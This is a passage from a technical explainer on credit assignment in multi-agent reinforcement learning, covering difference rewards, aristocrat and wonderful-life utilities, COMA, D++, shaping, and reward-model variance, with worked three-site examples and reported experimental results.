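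With nine agents the result was reversed. Before training, a signal based on removing one agent's contribution had 0.41 times the noise of the shared reward in a team of three, but only 0.09 times in a team of nine. In teams of nine, agents trained on a version of this signal beat those trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. We would expect this from the calculation with N agents, though two team sizes are too few to show where the benefit begins.

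The noise doesn't have to grow with the team if the designer can replay a situation. *The Trace Is the State* compares several alternatives at the same decision point and continues the run from each one. The noise in an agent's credit then depends on the number of continuations and how much their results vary, rather than on the number of agents. But low noise doesn't help if the signal is also weak. When the paper estimated credit twice from separate halves of the data, the agreement between the two estimates was 0.64 in a chain of two agents and 0.16 in a chain of three. Both values were almost exactly those predicted from the signal's share of the variance.

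### Why a reward can't usually have both properties in full

A reward is perfectly learnable when it depends on the agent's own behaviour and nothing else, so that g_i = ψ(z_i) for some function ψ. Wolpert and Tumer use a very small example to show that such a reward may be impossible to make factored. Let z_i and z_-i each be a single number, positive or negative, and let

G = z_i × z_-i.

When agent i increases z_i, G rises if z_-i is positive and falls if z_-i is negative, so a factored reward has to do the same. The function ψ can't, because it doesn't depend on z_-i. If ψ rises with z_i, then whenever z_-i is negative, *every* change that raises the agent's reward hurts the principal. Wolpert and Tumer call this "anti-factored".

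Two robots carrying a table have this problem. Each can pull left or right, and the table moves only if they pull the same way. A reward for pulling left is easy to learn from, but it rewards the wrong action whenever the other robot pulls right.

A reward can be both factored and perfectly learnable for agent i if and only if G ranks agent i's options in the same order, including ties, whatever the other agents do.

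- **If such a reward exists, the ranking is fixed.** Take any two options a and b. Because the reward is factored, G prefers a to b exactly when ψ(a) is greater than ψ(b). The others' behaviour doesn't enter into ψ, so it can't change which option G prefers. The same goes for ties.
- **If the ranking is fixed, such a reward exists.** Pick any one behaviour of the other agents, call it r, and set ψ(z_i) = G(z_i, r). This depends only on agent i. It ranks the options as G does when the others do r, and by assumption that is how G ranks them in every other case too.

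The sum of N contributions meets the condition, since the right action adds 1 to G whatever the other agents do. The product G = z_i × z_-i also meets it if z_-i is always positive, because the other agents then affect how much agent i's choice changes G but not which choice is better. If z_-i can also be zero, the condition fails, but only because all of agent i's options give the same G when z_-i is zero.

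This kind of reward also avoids the problem with average rewards that ruled out √G. If one option is better for the principal whatever the other agents do, it is also better on average, so uncertainty about the other agents can't lead the agent to the wrong choice.

The three sites fail the condition. The principal does best with agent 3 at B when agents 1 and 2 are both at A, and with agent 3 at A when they are both at B. No reward based on agent 3's site alone can favor the better site in both cases.

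The condition is demanding, because a team in which every agent meets it hardly has a coordination problem. Starting from any state, we can switch the agents to their top-ranked options one by one without ever lowering G. Those options together must therefore give the highest possible G, and each agent could have found its own without knowing anything about the others. Salespeople with separate territories might be in this position, but rovers that can photograph the same rock are not.

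In most teams, then, the designer has to give up some factoredness or some learnability. The designer can keep the reward fully factored and remove as much noise as that allows, for example by choosing a difference reward's baseline to minimise opacity, or accept a slightly misaligned reward that is much easier to learn from. Wolpert and Tumer advise putting more weight on factoredness as the team approaches a Nash equilibrium. If the rewards are still misaligned then, the agents may settle in a state that is best for each of their own rewards but not for G.

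## Difference rewards: subtracting what the agent cannot change

A difference reward is the global objective minus a baseline that the agent can't affect:

D_i(z) = G(z) − b(z_-i).

The baseline b can be any function of what the other agents do. In the three-site example it was the value of G with agent 3 removed. Every reward of this form is factored, because the baseline cancels when agent i alone changes its behaviour:

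D_i(z_i, z_-i) − D_i(z_i′, z_-i) = G(z_i, z_-i) − G(z_i′, z_-i).

The same equation limits how much a baseline can reduce noise. Since b doesn't appear on the right-hand side, the difference in reward between two of the agent's options varies with the others' behaviour exactly as the difference in G does. For agent 3, going to B instead of A raises G by 6 when agents 1 and 2 are both at A but lowers it by 10 when both are at B. No baseline changes these differences, so an agent that doesn't know where the others are heading still faces this variation.

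A baseline can remove only variation that affects all of the agent's options equally, such as a discovery that another rover makes on the far side of the map. When the agents' contributions add up, all of the noise is of this kind, so a baseline can remove it completely.

### The baseline with the least noise

Some baselines remove more noise than others, and we can calculate which removes the most. Suppose agent i picks option a with probability f(a), and the other agents' behaviour in a round doesn't depend on that choice.

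1. For each behaviour of the others, let m(z_-i) be the average of G over agent i's own options, weighted by f. Then G(a, z_-i) = m(z_-i) + r(a, z_-i), where r is the amount by which option a beats that average.
2. The reward is therefore D_i = [m(z_-i) − b(z_-i)] + r(a, z_-i).
3. The noise in the reward for option a is its variance as the others' behaviour varies. Averaged over the options, this comes to Var(m − b) + Σ f(a)·Var(r(a, ·)). The cross terms drop out because r averages to zero over the options, whatever the others do.
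4. The second term doesn't contain b. It is the noise from interaction, which no baseline can touch. The first term is zero when b equals m, or differs from it only by a constant.

The best baseline is the average of G over the agent's options. The baseline doesn't change the gaps between the options' average rewards, so the least noisy difference reward is also the most learnable. Tumer and Wolpert call the reward with this baseline the aristocrat utility, because it compares the agent's actual action with its average action.

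With agents 1 and 2 at A, G is 10 if agent 3 goes to A, 16 if it goes to B and 14 if it goes to C. If agent 3 is equally likely to choose each site, the average is about 13.33. Subtracting this average from G gives an aristocrat utility of about −3.33 at A, 2.67 at B and 0.67 at C. Subtracting the value of G without agent 3 instead gives 0, 6 and 4. Under both rewards, B scores 6 more than A and 2 more than C.

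### A baseline that moves with the agent

The aristocrat utility has what Wolpert and Tumer call a self-consistency problem. Its baseline depends on how likely the agent is to choose each option, and those probabilities change as the agent learns from the reward. The reward is then no longer the aristocrat utility for the agent's new behaviour.

The three sites show how this can mislead a learner. Suppose agent 3 keeps a running estimate of the reward for each site. While it chooses at random, it records −3.33 for A, 2.67 for B and 0.67 for C, so it correctly shifts towards B. But as B becomes nearly certain, the baseline rises towards 16, the value of G with agent 3 at B, and the reward for B falls towards zero. The old estimate of 0.67 for C is then higher than the estimate for B, although C is still worse for the principal. If agent 3 goes back to C, it will get about −2 and correct its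 estimate, but it will have wasted time responding to a change in its own baseline.

The average reward also doesn't track the agent's progress. If the baseline always uses the current probabilities, the agent's expected reward is zero under any policy, because the reward compares each action with that policy's average.

A designer can avoid this by keeping the weights fixed, for example by always giving every option equal weight. The baseline then depends only on the other agents, so it does not change as the agent learns, but it no longer minimises the noise for the agent's current behaviour.

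### Fixing the agent's action

Wolpert and Tumer's usual remedy is simpler. They replace the agent's action with a fixed one, c_i, and leave everyone else's as it was:

WLU_i(z) = G(z) − G(c_i, z_-i).

This is the wonderful life utility. The name comes from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born. When c_i is a null action, which is equivalent to removing the agent from the system, the reward is the removal version from the three-site example. Wolpert and Tumer relate it to what economists call endogenising an externality, which means making someone bear the effects of their actions on others. Computing the wonderful life utility takes only one extra evaluation of G, while the aristocrat utility requires evaluating G for every option the agent has.

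The fixed action doesn't have to be null, or even one the agent could take. Wolpert and Tumer write an agent's choice among three options as a row of numbers, such as (0, 1, 0) for the second option. The null action is then (0, 0, 0), and the average action is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), as though the agent did a third of each. Subtracting G of the average action approximates the aristocrat utility, which subtracts the average of G over the agent's actions. The two are equal if G is linear in how the agent divides its effort among the options, and they should be close if G is fairly smooth.

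For the three sites, the accuracy of the approximation depends on how the program scores a third of a visit. If a third of a visit to an otherwise empty site earns a third of the site's value, the approximation is exact. If any fraction of a visit counts in full, the average action covers all three sites and the baseline is always 20. Subtracting a constant removes no noise, so this reward would be no easier to learn from than the team reward.

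The choice of baseline matters more when agents 1 and 2 pick their sites at random:

| Baseline | D_3 at A, B, C when the others are at A | Average variance when the others choose at random |
|---|---|---|
| None (team reward) | 10, 16, 14 | 17.9 |
| Agent 3 removed | 0, 6, 4 | 12.5 |
| Agent 3 fixed at A | 0, 6, 4 | 26.5 |
| Average over agent 3's options | −3.33, 2.67, 0.67 | 10.7 |

The number of trials an agent needs is roughly proportional to the variance. Compared with the team reward, agent 3 would need about 30 percent fewer trials with the removal baseline and about 40 percent fewer with the average baseline. The remaining variance of 10.7 is interaction noise.

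Fixing agent 3 at A is just as factored as the other choices, but it makes the reward noisier than the team reward. When agent 3 goes to B or C, its reward varies with whether another agent covers the most valuable site. Subtracting a term therefore doesn't necessarily improve the reward, and a carelessly chosen "default action", which some designs require, can do harm.

### Tests on the bar problem and on faulty devices

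In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer tested three fixed actions in another version of the bar problem. Sixty agents chose among attendance patterns for a seven-night week. The paper compared the team reward with three wonderful life utilities, which fixed the agent's action at attending no night, attending every night, or the average action, and it averaged the results over 100 runs. Fixing the action at the average did best, well ahead of fixing it at no night. The team reward did badly, and it fell further behind as the number of agents grew.

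A rough calculation shows why the average is a safe choice. When there are many agents, one agent has only a small effect on each night. Suppose the value of one extra visitor varies independently from night to night, with the same variance v. The noise in agent i's reward is then:

| Fixed action | Each agent attends one night | Each agent attends six nights |
|---|---|---|
| No nights | v | 6v |
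| Every night | 6v | v |
| Average | 0.86v | 0.86v |

When agents attend one night a week, the null action is nearly as good a baseline as the average action, because attending no nights is close to what they usually do. When they attend six nights, the null baseline leaves in the noise from all six, even though each agent is only deciding which night to miss. The average action works in both cases, so the designer doesn't need to know which applies.

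The team reward was factored in this experiment too, so its poor results came from noise rather than from conflicting incentives. The other 59 agents change the enjoyment on all seven nights, which hides the small effect of one agent's switch.

Tumer and Wolpert later compared the aristocrat utility itself with a wonderful life utility on a different problem, choosing a subset of measuring devices whose fixed errors cancel as nearly as possible. An agent for each device decided whether to include it. With 100 devices and only 200 rounds, agents using the aristocrat utility did best, and agents using the team reward had great difficulty learning. A greedy search, which kept a new random subset whenever it beat the best so far, performed between the two.

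The aristocrat utility's lead over the search grew with the number of devices, reaching a factor of twenty with 1,000. A larger collection offers more ways for errors to cancel, but it also exposes each agent to more noise. Only the aristocrat utility gained more from the extra devices than random selection did. Each agent in this test had just two options, so the average was easy to compute. The advantage over search depends partly on the short runs, which left no time for slower methods such as simulated annealing.

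### The same subtraction in policy-gradient learning

Policy-gradient methods get around the self-consistency problem because they don't keep old reward estimates for each action. They adjust the action probabilities directly. In a common version, agent 3 holds a number for each site, its preference, and a higher preference makes that site more likely. If p is the current probability of B, then after each round the preference for B changes in proportion to

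- reward × (1 − p), if the agent went to B,
- −reward × p, if it went anywhere else.

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward changes individual updates but not their average, as long as b doesn't depend on the agent's action. The first case happens with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so the baseline's average effect is −p(1 − p)b + (1 − p)pb = 0. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) likewise allows any baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's action.

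With agents 1 and 2 at A and all three sites equally likely, the updates to agent 3's preference for B are:

| Agent 3 visits | Update from the team reward | Update from the aristocrat utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3.33 | 1.11 |
| B | 10.67 | 1.78 |
| C | −4.67 | −0.22 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Both rewards increase the preference for B at the same average rate. But with the team reward, a single visit to C lowers it by five times that average, so the agent needs many rounds before the upward trend emerges. The aristocrat utility's baseline may change from round to round as the policy changes. This is harmless here because its average effect is zero whatever the agent's current policy is.

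Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, built a widely used method on this fact, which they call COMA. They wanted to train teams in the video game StarCraft, where an ordinary difference reward would have required replaying each moment with one agent's action changed. The game doesn't allow this. COMA instead trains a neural network, the critic, to estimate Q(s, u), the total future reward when the team takes the joint action u in the state s. Agent i's learning signal is

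A_i(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ π_i(u_i′)·Q(s, (u_i′, u_-i)),

where the sum runs over all the actions u_i′ that agent i could have taken, and π_i(u_i′) is the probability of each. This is the aristocrat utility with Q in place of G. The critic receives the other agents' actions as an input and returns a value for each of agent i's actions in one pass, so it never has to list every joint action. Only training needs the critic. Afterwards each agent acts on what it can see for itself.

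Foerster and colleagues compared COMA with a variant that had a similar critic but subtracted a baseline common to all agents, the estimated value of the state. That baseline can't remove the noise from what the other agents have just done. COMA won more battles on all four maps:

| Units on each side | COMA, % won | Common baseline, % won |
|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87 | 83 |
| 5 marines | 81 | 71 |
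| 5 wraiths | 82 | 76 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 47 | 39 |

These gains are moderate, and with three marines the margins of error overlap. We would also expect a baseline to help least in small teams. On the map with dragoons and zealots, a simple hand-written rule won 63 percent of its battles, more than either method.

### Rewards for actions with later effects

COMA's weak point is its critic, which has to predict the total future reward from the actions of every agent. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) note in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* that the critic learns partly from its own earlier predictions, so its targets change during training. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, works with the immediate reward instead. At each step it subtracts the average reward over the agent's possible actions, and it then adds up these differences over the rest of the run. If the designer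 doesn't know the reward function, a second version trains a network to predict the immediate reward, which is an ordinary regression problem with fixed targets.

Castellini and colleagues tested Dr.Reinforce on two small grid worlds, one where agents spread out over landmarks and one where they chase a moving target. With the exact reward function, Dr.Reinforce learned good policies at every team size. The version with a learned reward function also beat COMA on both tasks, though in larger teams it fell well short of the exact version on the landmark task. In teams of five or more, COMA did worse on the chase task than agents with no difference reward. The results may slightly overstate Dr.Reinforce's advantage, because every method's learning rates were tuned only on teams of three.

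However, subtracting step by step can, in theory, teach an agent to act against the principal's interest. Suppose an agent can open a gate in round one, which lowers G by 1, and an open gate raises G by 10 in round two whatever the agent does then. Opening the gate is worth 9 to the principal. But the difference reward in round two compares the agent's action only with its other possible actions in that round, and the gate is open in all of them, so the reward is 10 − 10 = 0. Over the two rounds, the agent earns 1 less by opening the gate than by leaving it shut, so it learns to leave it shut.

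The baseline in round two included the gate, which the agent had affected. Castellini and colleagues argue that their baseline leaves the average update unchanged, but their proof assumes that the baselines of later steps don't depend on the agent's current action. That assumption holds in single-step problems but not in general. The error matters less when good actions bring immediate rewards.

COMA doesn't have this problem if its critic is accurate, because Q already includes the later reward when COMA compares the two actions in round one. Another solution is to remove the agent from the whole history. Without the agent, the gate stays shut and G is 0 throughout, so opening it earns the full 9. Wolpert and Tumer's definition of factoredness treats time this way, but it requires the designer to work out everything that would have happened after the first step.

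### Adding hints about the task

A difference reward measures what an agent contributed, but it doesn't show where to look for improvements. Designers often add a bonus to guide the agent, but the bonus can teach the wrong behavior. In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) recall a program that was learning to ride a bicycle to a destination. It received a bonus for every moment it stayed balanced, and it learned to ride in circles.

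Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which is a guess at how good it is to be there, and an agent moving from s to s′ receives the extra reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount that the agent applies to future rewards. With γ = 1, the bonuses over a run from s_0 to s_T add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), since every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the final potential is zero, the total is −Φ(s_0) whatever route the agent took. Riding in a circle gains nothing. In a team, this kind of bonus can change which joint behaviour the agents end up with, but it doesn't change the set of Nash equilibria.

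Devlin and colleagues combined shaping with difference rewards in two ways. Their first method, DRiP, adds a hand-written potential to the difference reward. They tested it on a beach version of the bar problem, in which 100 agents choose among five sections that are each best with seven visitors. The best arrangement overcrowds one section so that the other four stay pleasant. DRiP converged 23.8 times faster than the difference reward alone, but the potential in that test assigned each agent, by number, a section to prefer, which supplied most of the solution. With a misleading potential that drew agents to slightly overcrowded sections, the final result was worse, though still about as good as the result from the team reward with the most helpful potential they tried.

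The hint in a second task was much vaguer. Four agents on a large grid had to observe four points of interest near the corners, and the potential only encouraged them to leave the centre. DRiP's final score was 196 percent higher than that of the difference reward alone, which also scored lower than the local reward. Only the best observation of each point counted towards G, so an agent that was not the best observer of any point got a difference reward of zero wherever it moved. The difference reward was perfectly aligned but gave that agent nothing to learn from, whereas its local reward rose as it approached a point.

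Their second method, CaP, needs no hand-written hint. It keeps the team reward and uses G without agent i as the potential. CaP beat the plain team reward in every test and is guaranteed to preserve its Nash equilibria. Difference rewards do not have this guarantee in problems with several steps. Devlin and colleagues infer from an earlier theorem on shaping that difference rewards must fail to preserve the equilibria in some of these problems, and the gate is one example.

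### Working with unfamiliar teammates

Difference rewards have also been used in teams where only one agent is learning. *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement* (Nigam, Parikh and colleagues, 2025, for the AAMAS 2026 conference) considers an agent that must work with teammates it has never met, with no time to practise. The agent trains beforehand with several other teammates and keeps the policies it learned. In the new team, it takes the action with the highest estimated value under any of those policies.

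These estimates include the old teammates' contributions, so they can be wrong when the agent joins a new team. In one test, an agent had learned to collect red objects beside a teammate that collected orange and yellow ones. Its new teammate collected only yellow, so once the red objects were gone, the agent should have switched to its other policy and collected the orange ones. With values based on the team reward, it kept to the first policy, because that policy's estimate still included all the orange objects the old teammate would have collected.

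Nigam and colleagues therefore recompute the values from difference rewards, which leave out most of what the teammate contributes. They use an average baseline that weights all actions equally. Weighting by the agent's own probabilities would make every difference reward zero, because each stored policy always picks the same action in a given state, so the average would equal that action's own value.

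In the two tests where the library contained the skills the agent needed, difference rewards raised its score from 87 to 96 percent and from 82 to 94 percent of the score of an agent trained with the new partner. In a third test, where nothing in the library fitted the new partner, the score fell from 77 to 70 percent. The method does not guarantee improvement, because the values still come from runs with the old teammates. On a cooking task where the steps had to happen in order, it reached only 36 percent of the specially trained agent's score, though the best alternative reached 5 percent.

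## Informativeness: what an aligned reward tells the agent, and what some misalignment buys

A reward can be perfectly factored and still give an agent nothing to go on. Its informativeness is how much an observed reward tells the agent about which of its actions is better, and this can be low for three reasons:

- The other agents' behaviour moves the reward so much that the agent can't make out its own effect. The team reward has this problem in a team of a hundred.
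- The reward is flat, meaning that the agent's options all pay the same or nearly the same.
- Nobody can compute the reward from what the agents observe.

Learnability measures only the noise from other agents. Suppose an agent has 1,000 options, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the rest give 0, whatever other agents do. The other agents add no noise, so learnability is infinite. But an agent that tries the options in random order will need about 500 tries, on average, to find the one with a nonzero reward. Learnability also assumes that someone can work out the reward.

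### A site that needs two visitors

Let's add a fourth site, X, to the three-site example. It is worth 12, but only if at least two agents visit it. Sites A, B and C are still worth 10, 6 and 4. The best plan is now to send two agents to X and one to A, which gives a G of 22.

Suppose the agents are at A, B and C, so that G is 20. If agent 3 leaves C for X, G falls to 16 and the agent's difference reward falls from 4 to 0. This is correct for the move on its own, since a lone visit to X achieves nothing. But agent 3 would also get 0 for joining agent 1 at A, so its reward is the same for a wasted visit as for the first half of a good plan. No agent can raise G by moving alone, and G stays at 20.

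Useful feedback gets rarer as a task needs more agents. If six agents choose among four sites at random and X needs all six, an agent's visit to X counts only once in 1,024 visits on average.

Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, proposed a reward for tasks like this. Where a difference reward removes agent i from the team, D++ adds n copies of it, all doing what agent i is doing:

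D++(i, n) = [G(z with n copies of agent i added) − G(z)] / n.

For a lone agent at X, one copy is enough. With agents 1 and 2 at A and B, the copy would raise G from 16 to 28, so the D++ reward is 12. Dividing by n makes the reward smaller when a site is five partners short than when it is one short. Zerbel and Tumer (2020) point out in *The Power of Suggestion* that setting n to −1 turns the formula into the ordinary difference reward.

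D++ can't replace the difference reward altogether, because it pays nothing at a site that already has enough visitors. The method therefore computes both. Agent i gets its difference reward unless hypothetical partners would bring it more, in which case the method adds copies one at a time until a reward appears. With agents 1 and 2 at A and B, agent 3's options are:

| Agent 3 visits | G | Difference reward | Reward with D++ |
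|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| X | 16 | 0 | 12 |

Agent 3 now prefers X to C, although C is better for the principal, so the reward is no longer factored. Any reward that marks X as promising must lose some factoredness, because G is the same at X as at A and B.

In this case the misalignment helps the team. Once agent 3 is at X, agent 2 can raise its reward from 6 to 12 by joining it, which raises G from 16 to 22, the value of the best plan. Agent 1 earns 10 at A and would earn nothing as a third visitor to X, so it stays at A. Agents that move one at a time and accept only moves that raise G could not have taken this path, because its first step lowers G from 20 to 16.

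The same reward can also do lasting damage. Suppose X needs all three agents, and they again start at A, B and C, where G is 20.

1. Agent 3 moves from C to X. It is two partners short, so D++ pays 12/2 = 6, which beats the 4 it was getting. G falls to 16.
2. Agent 2 moves from B to X. Now only one partner is missing, so its reward rises from 6 to 12. G falls to 10.
3. Agent 1 moves from A to X and completes the group. Its reward rises from 10 to 12, and G rises to 12.

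Each agent raised its own reward at every step, yet the principal's objective G fell from 20 to 12. D++ counts what a site would be worth with enough partners, but not what those partners would give up by coming. The agents will stay at X, because any agent that left would lower G to 10 or less. Switching back to the ordinary difference reward wouldn't make them leave.

### Hypothetical partners in practice

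Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D++ in simulations where 12 robots had to observe 10 points of interest. Each point counted only if three robots observed it together, or six in a harder version. Robots trained with D++ did better than those trained with the team reward or the difference reward.

Zerbel and Tumer found clearer limits. In one of their tests, six rovers had time to visit only one of two points, and each point needed all six. With the team reward or the difference reward, the rovers failed to coordinate in all 30 runs. With D++ they sometimes succeeded, but they usually split between the two points. D++ rewards a rover for going to either point, so it doesn't ensure that they all go to the same one.

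Zerbel and Tumer's remedy was to let a supervisor choose the hypothetical partners. At a point the supervisor favours, the rover gets partners that complete the task. At any other point it gets "null partners", which do nothing, so the D++ term is zero. For example, a supervisor might use helpful partners for a triangle that lacks two observers and null partners for a six-sided structure that lacks five, since five more rovers are much less likely to turn up.

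The clearest results came from a test with three rovers and two points, worth 10 and 4, each of which needed all three rovers. Under the same reward formula, the team learned to go to the better point in all 30 runs when the supervisor favoured it, and went to the worse point in 83 percent of runs when the supervisor favoured that one. A supervisor's suggestions can therefore make coordination much more reliable, but the principal then depends on the supervisor's judgement as well as on G.

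Copies of the agent are also the wrong partners when a task needs robots of different types. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer (2019), in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, found that mixed teams using standard D++ failed to coordinate. They had each agent learn which types of partner tended to produce a reward, and this method outperformed picking the types at random by more than 40 percent.

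Rewards can also be flat for agents that only help others do the work. Gonzalez, Viswanathan and Tumer note in *Indirect Credit Assignment in a Multiagent System* that shaped rewards work poorly when an agent's actions don't directly affect the team's score. Suppose a rover clears a path for a teammate, which then photographs a rock. If we remove the first rover but leave the teammate's recorded route unchanged, the photograph still counts and the first rover gets no credit. Gonzalez and colleagues propose a reward that also credits indirect effects.

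### Measuring partial alignment

If a designer may give up some factoredness, it helps to know how much. Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, defined the degree of factoredness for this purpose. Starting from a state z, we sample alternatives z′ that differ only in what agent i does, and compute

F_i(z) = (number of z′ with [g_i(z) − g_i(z′)] × [G(z) − G(z′)] > 0) / (number of z′).

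The product is positive when the agent reward and G move in the same direction, so F_i is the share of sampled unilateral changes for which this happens. For the local reward in the original three-site example, that share was 12/27.

The formula, taken literally, counts ties as disagreements. Six of those 27 comparisons leave G unchanged, so even the team reward, which is G itself, would score only 21 out of 27. Agogino and Tumer give the team reward a degree of 1, which is right if a tie in both G and the reward counts as agreement.

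A reward can have a high degree of factoredness and still have a serious fault, because the measure gives every comparison the same weight. Suppose an agent has 100 options, and its reward ranks 99 correctly but puts the worst at the top. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are in the wrong order, so the degree of factoredness is 98 percent. But an agent that learns this reward well will choose the worst option every time. Agents learn to choose whatever scores highest, so a mistake about the top-ranked option matters much more than a mistake among options the agent will soon abandon.

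A later paper, *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2022), uses "factoredness" for a different quantity, which compares any two joint moves, including pairs in which every agent acts differently. By that measure, even a difference reward isn't fully factored. With agents 1 and 2 at A and agent 3 at B, G is 16 and D_3 is 6. If agent 2 goes to B and agent 3 to C, G rises to 20 but D_3 falls to 4. This doesn't conflict with factoredness in the original sense, which only covers changes by agent 3 alone.

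### Thirty rovers in a fixed world and a changing one

Agogino and Tumer used the degree of factoredness in a study of simulated rovers, first reported in 2005 and published in a journal as *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (2008). Thirty rovers started near the centre of a 100-by-115-unit plane and had 15 time steps to observe points of interest. An observation was worth the point's value divided by the squared distance to the rover (with a lower limit on the distance). Only the closest observation of each point counted towards G.

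Each rover had eight sensor readings, which gave the approximate number of valuable points and the approximate number of other rovers in each of four directions. A small neural network turned the readings into a movement, and the simulation added 10 percent noise to every movement. The rovers learned by altering their networks at random and keeping the changes that tended to score well.

The study compared the team reward with three others:

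- The local reward added up the values of all the rover's own observations, as if no other rover existed.
- The difference reward paid a rover only for points where it was the closest observer, and only for the improvement over the next closest rover.
- A partial difference reward made the same kind of calculation with about 3 percent of the information.

The full difference reward may be impractical for real rovers because each one needs to know where all the others are. The team reward is easier to supply, since someone can compute a single number and broadcast it to the whole team.

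Before training the rovers, Agogino and Tumer let them move at random and calculated each reward's factoredness and learnability in the states they passed through. They then mapped the results by a rover's distance to points of interest and to other rovers. The local reward had low factoredness, and in part of the map it agreed with G less often than chance. The partial difference reward was much better aligned than the local reward and more learnable than the full difference reward. The team reward was generally hard to learn from, except close to the points of interest. In the changing world, picking a good reward with these maps was about a hundred times faster than running full simulations.

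The fixed world had fifteen points worth 3 each on the left and a single point worth 10 on the right. In this world, the rovers did better with the partial difference reward than with the full one. Leaving out most of the information made the reward less accurate, but it also removed some of the noise from other rovers, which more than made up for the lost accuracy.

In the changing world, each episode had 100 points of equal value in new random positions, so the rovers had to learn a general way of responding to their sensors. The partial difference reward now did worse than the full one. With the local reward, the team's performance declined as training went on, because the rovers kept learning to increase a reward that was poorly aligned with G.

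It isn't clear why the partial reward lost its advantage in the changing world, because that world had not only new maps in every episode but also many more points and a different layout. One possible reason is that crowding mattered more there, and a rover that knows little about its teammates can't tell when they would have covered a point anyway. The study doesn't establish a fixed trade-off between alignment and learnability, so a designer has to measure both in the task at hand.

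### Estimating a reward that nobody can compute

When agents can't compute a reward exactly, they can also try to learn an estimate of G. This is especially difficult with D++, which depends on what G would be with partners who aren't there. Dixit, Airiau and Tumer (2020) point out in *Gaussian Processes as Multiagent Reward Models* that calculating that value normally requires the formula for G, and many real tasks don't have one that the agents can use.

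An agent could train a neural network to predict G from the team's scores. But if a task needs several agents and they almost never arrive together, the training data contain almost no successes. The network then predicts much the same score everywhere, so adding hypothetical partners gives the agent no useful reward.

Dixit and colleagues used a Gaussian process instead, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a measure of how uncertain it is. Their reward adds a bonus for uncertainty:

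[Ĝ(with partners) + α × (standard deviation of that estimate) − G(z)] / n.

Here Ĝ is the predicted score and α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus makes places where the team has never coordinated look promising, because the model has little data on them. When a task needed only two observers, the neural network did about as well as the new method. With three or more, the network failed, while the new method stayed close to a version of D++ that used the exact formula, even for tasks that needed nine rovers.

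The bonus can also get a team out of a poor arrangement. In one test, rovers started inside two rings of points, worth 5 each on the inner ring and 15 each on the outer ring. Every point needed three observers. Rovers using D++ with the exact formula settled on the inner ring, because G fell whenever one of them left its group to explore. Rovers with the uncertainty bonus also began there but later moved to the outer ring, so they took longer to settle but ended with a higher score. When the inner ring was worth more, these rovers explored the outer ring and then came back.

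The misalignment from this bonus fades, because the bonus shrinks as the agents gather data and the uncertainty falls. But the D++ reward for a lone agent at site X stays at 12 however many times the agent waits there and no other agent comes.

To handle missing information, Kim and colleagues instead have each agent learn a filter that splits its observations into features related to its own contribution and features related to everyone else's. The agent estimates the baseline from the second group. Training adjusts the filter to raise an estimate of learnability. Kim and colleagues report better performance and faster training than with existing methods, particularly in tasks with many agents.

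### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Flatness can also slow down a learner that has no teammates. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores answers and has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. They usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. This accuracy is the degree of factoredness for a single agent, with the true reward in place of G.

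*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy isn't enough to make a reward model a good teacher. A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still give almost the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to produce. The paper measures this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the language model's own answers. This variance is different from sampling noise, which plays no part in the proofs because they assume that the learner knows the exact slope of its expected reward.

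To see why low variance slows learning, let p_a be the probability that the learner chooses option a, r_a the reward for that option, and r̄ the average reward. As in the policy-gradient example with agent 3, the learner has a preference for each option.

1. If the preference for option a goes up slightly, the expected reward changes at the rate p_a(r_a − r̄).
2. The squares of these rates add up to Σ p_a²(r_a − r̄)².
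3. Since no probability is above 1, this sum is at most Σ p_a(r_a − r̄)², which is the reward variance.

The overall slope is therefore no steeper than the square root of the reward variance. For example, with agents 1 and 2 at A, agent 3's difference rewards at A, B and C are 0, 6 and 4. If it chooses all three sites equally often, the variance is 6.2. If it already chooses A 98 percent of the time, the variance is 0.5 and the slope is about 12 times smaller. The reward ranks the sites correctly in both cases, but the agent is slow to change when it already goes to A almost every time.

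A gentle slope at the start doesn't prove that learning will be slow, since it could quickly become steeper. Razin and colleagues show that this can't happen fast enough to help when the variance is low. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3),

where V is the average reward variance at the start of training. If V is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's own score. The constant in front depends on the size of the improvement, the length of the answers, the network and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Because the theorem gives only a minimum, high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

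Two further theorems apply to a simplified learner with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. The first shows that, for any starting point, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the learner improves as slowly as we like, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it improves much faster. The inaccurate model speeds up learning by scoring one good answer far above all the others, which it ranks in the wrong order. The second shows that the best reward model depends on the learner, since the same reward model can give widely varying scores to one learner's likely answers and nearly equal scores to another's.

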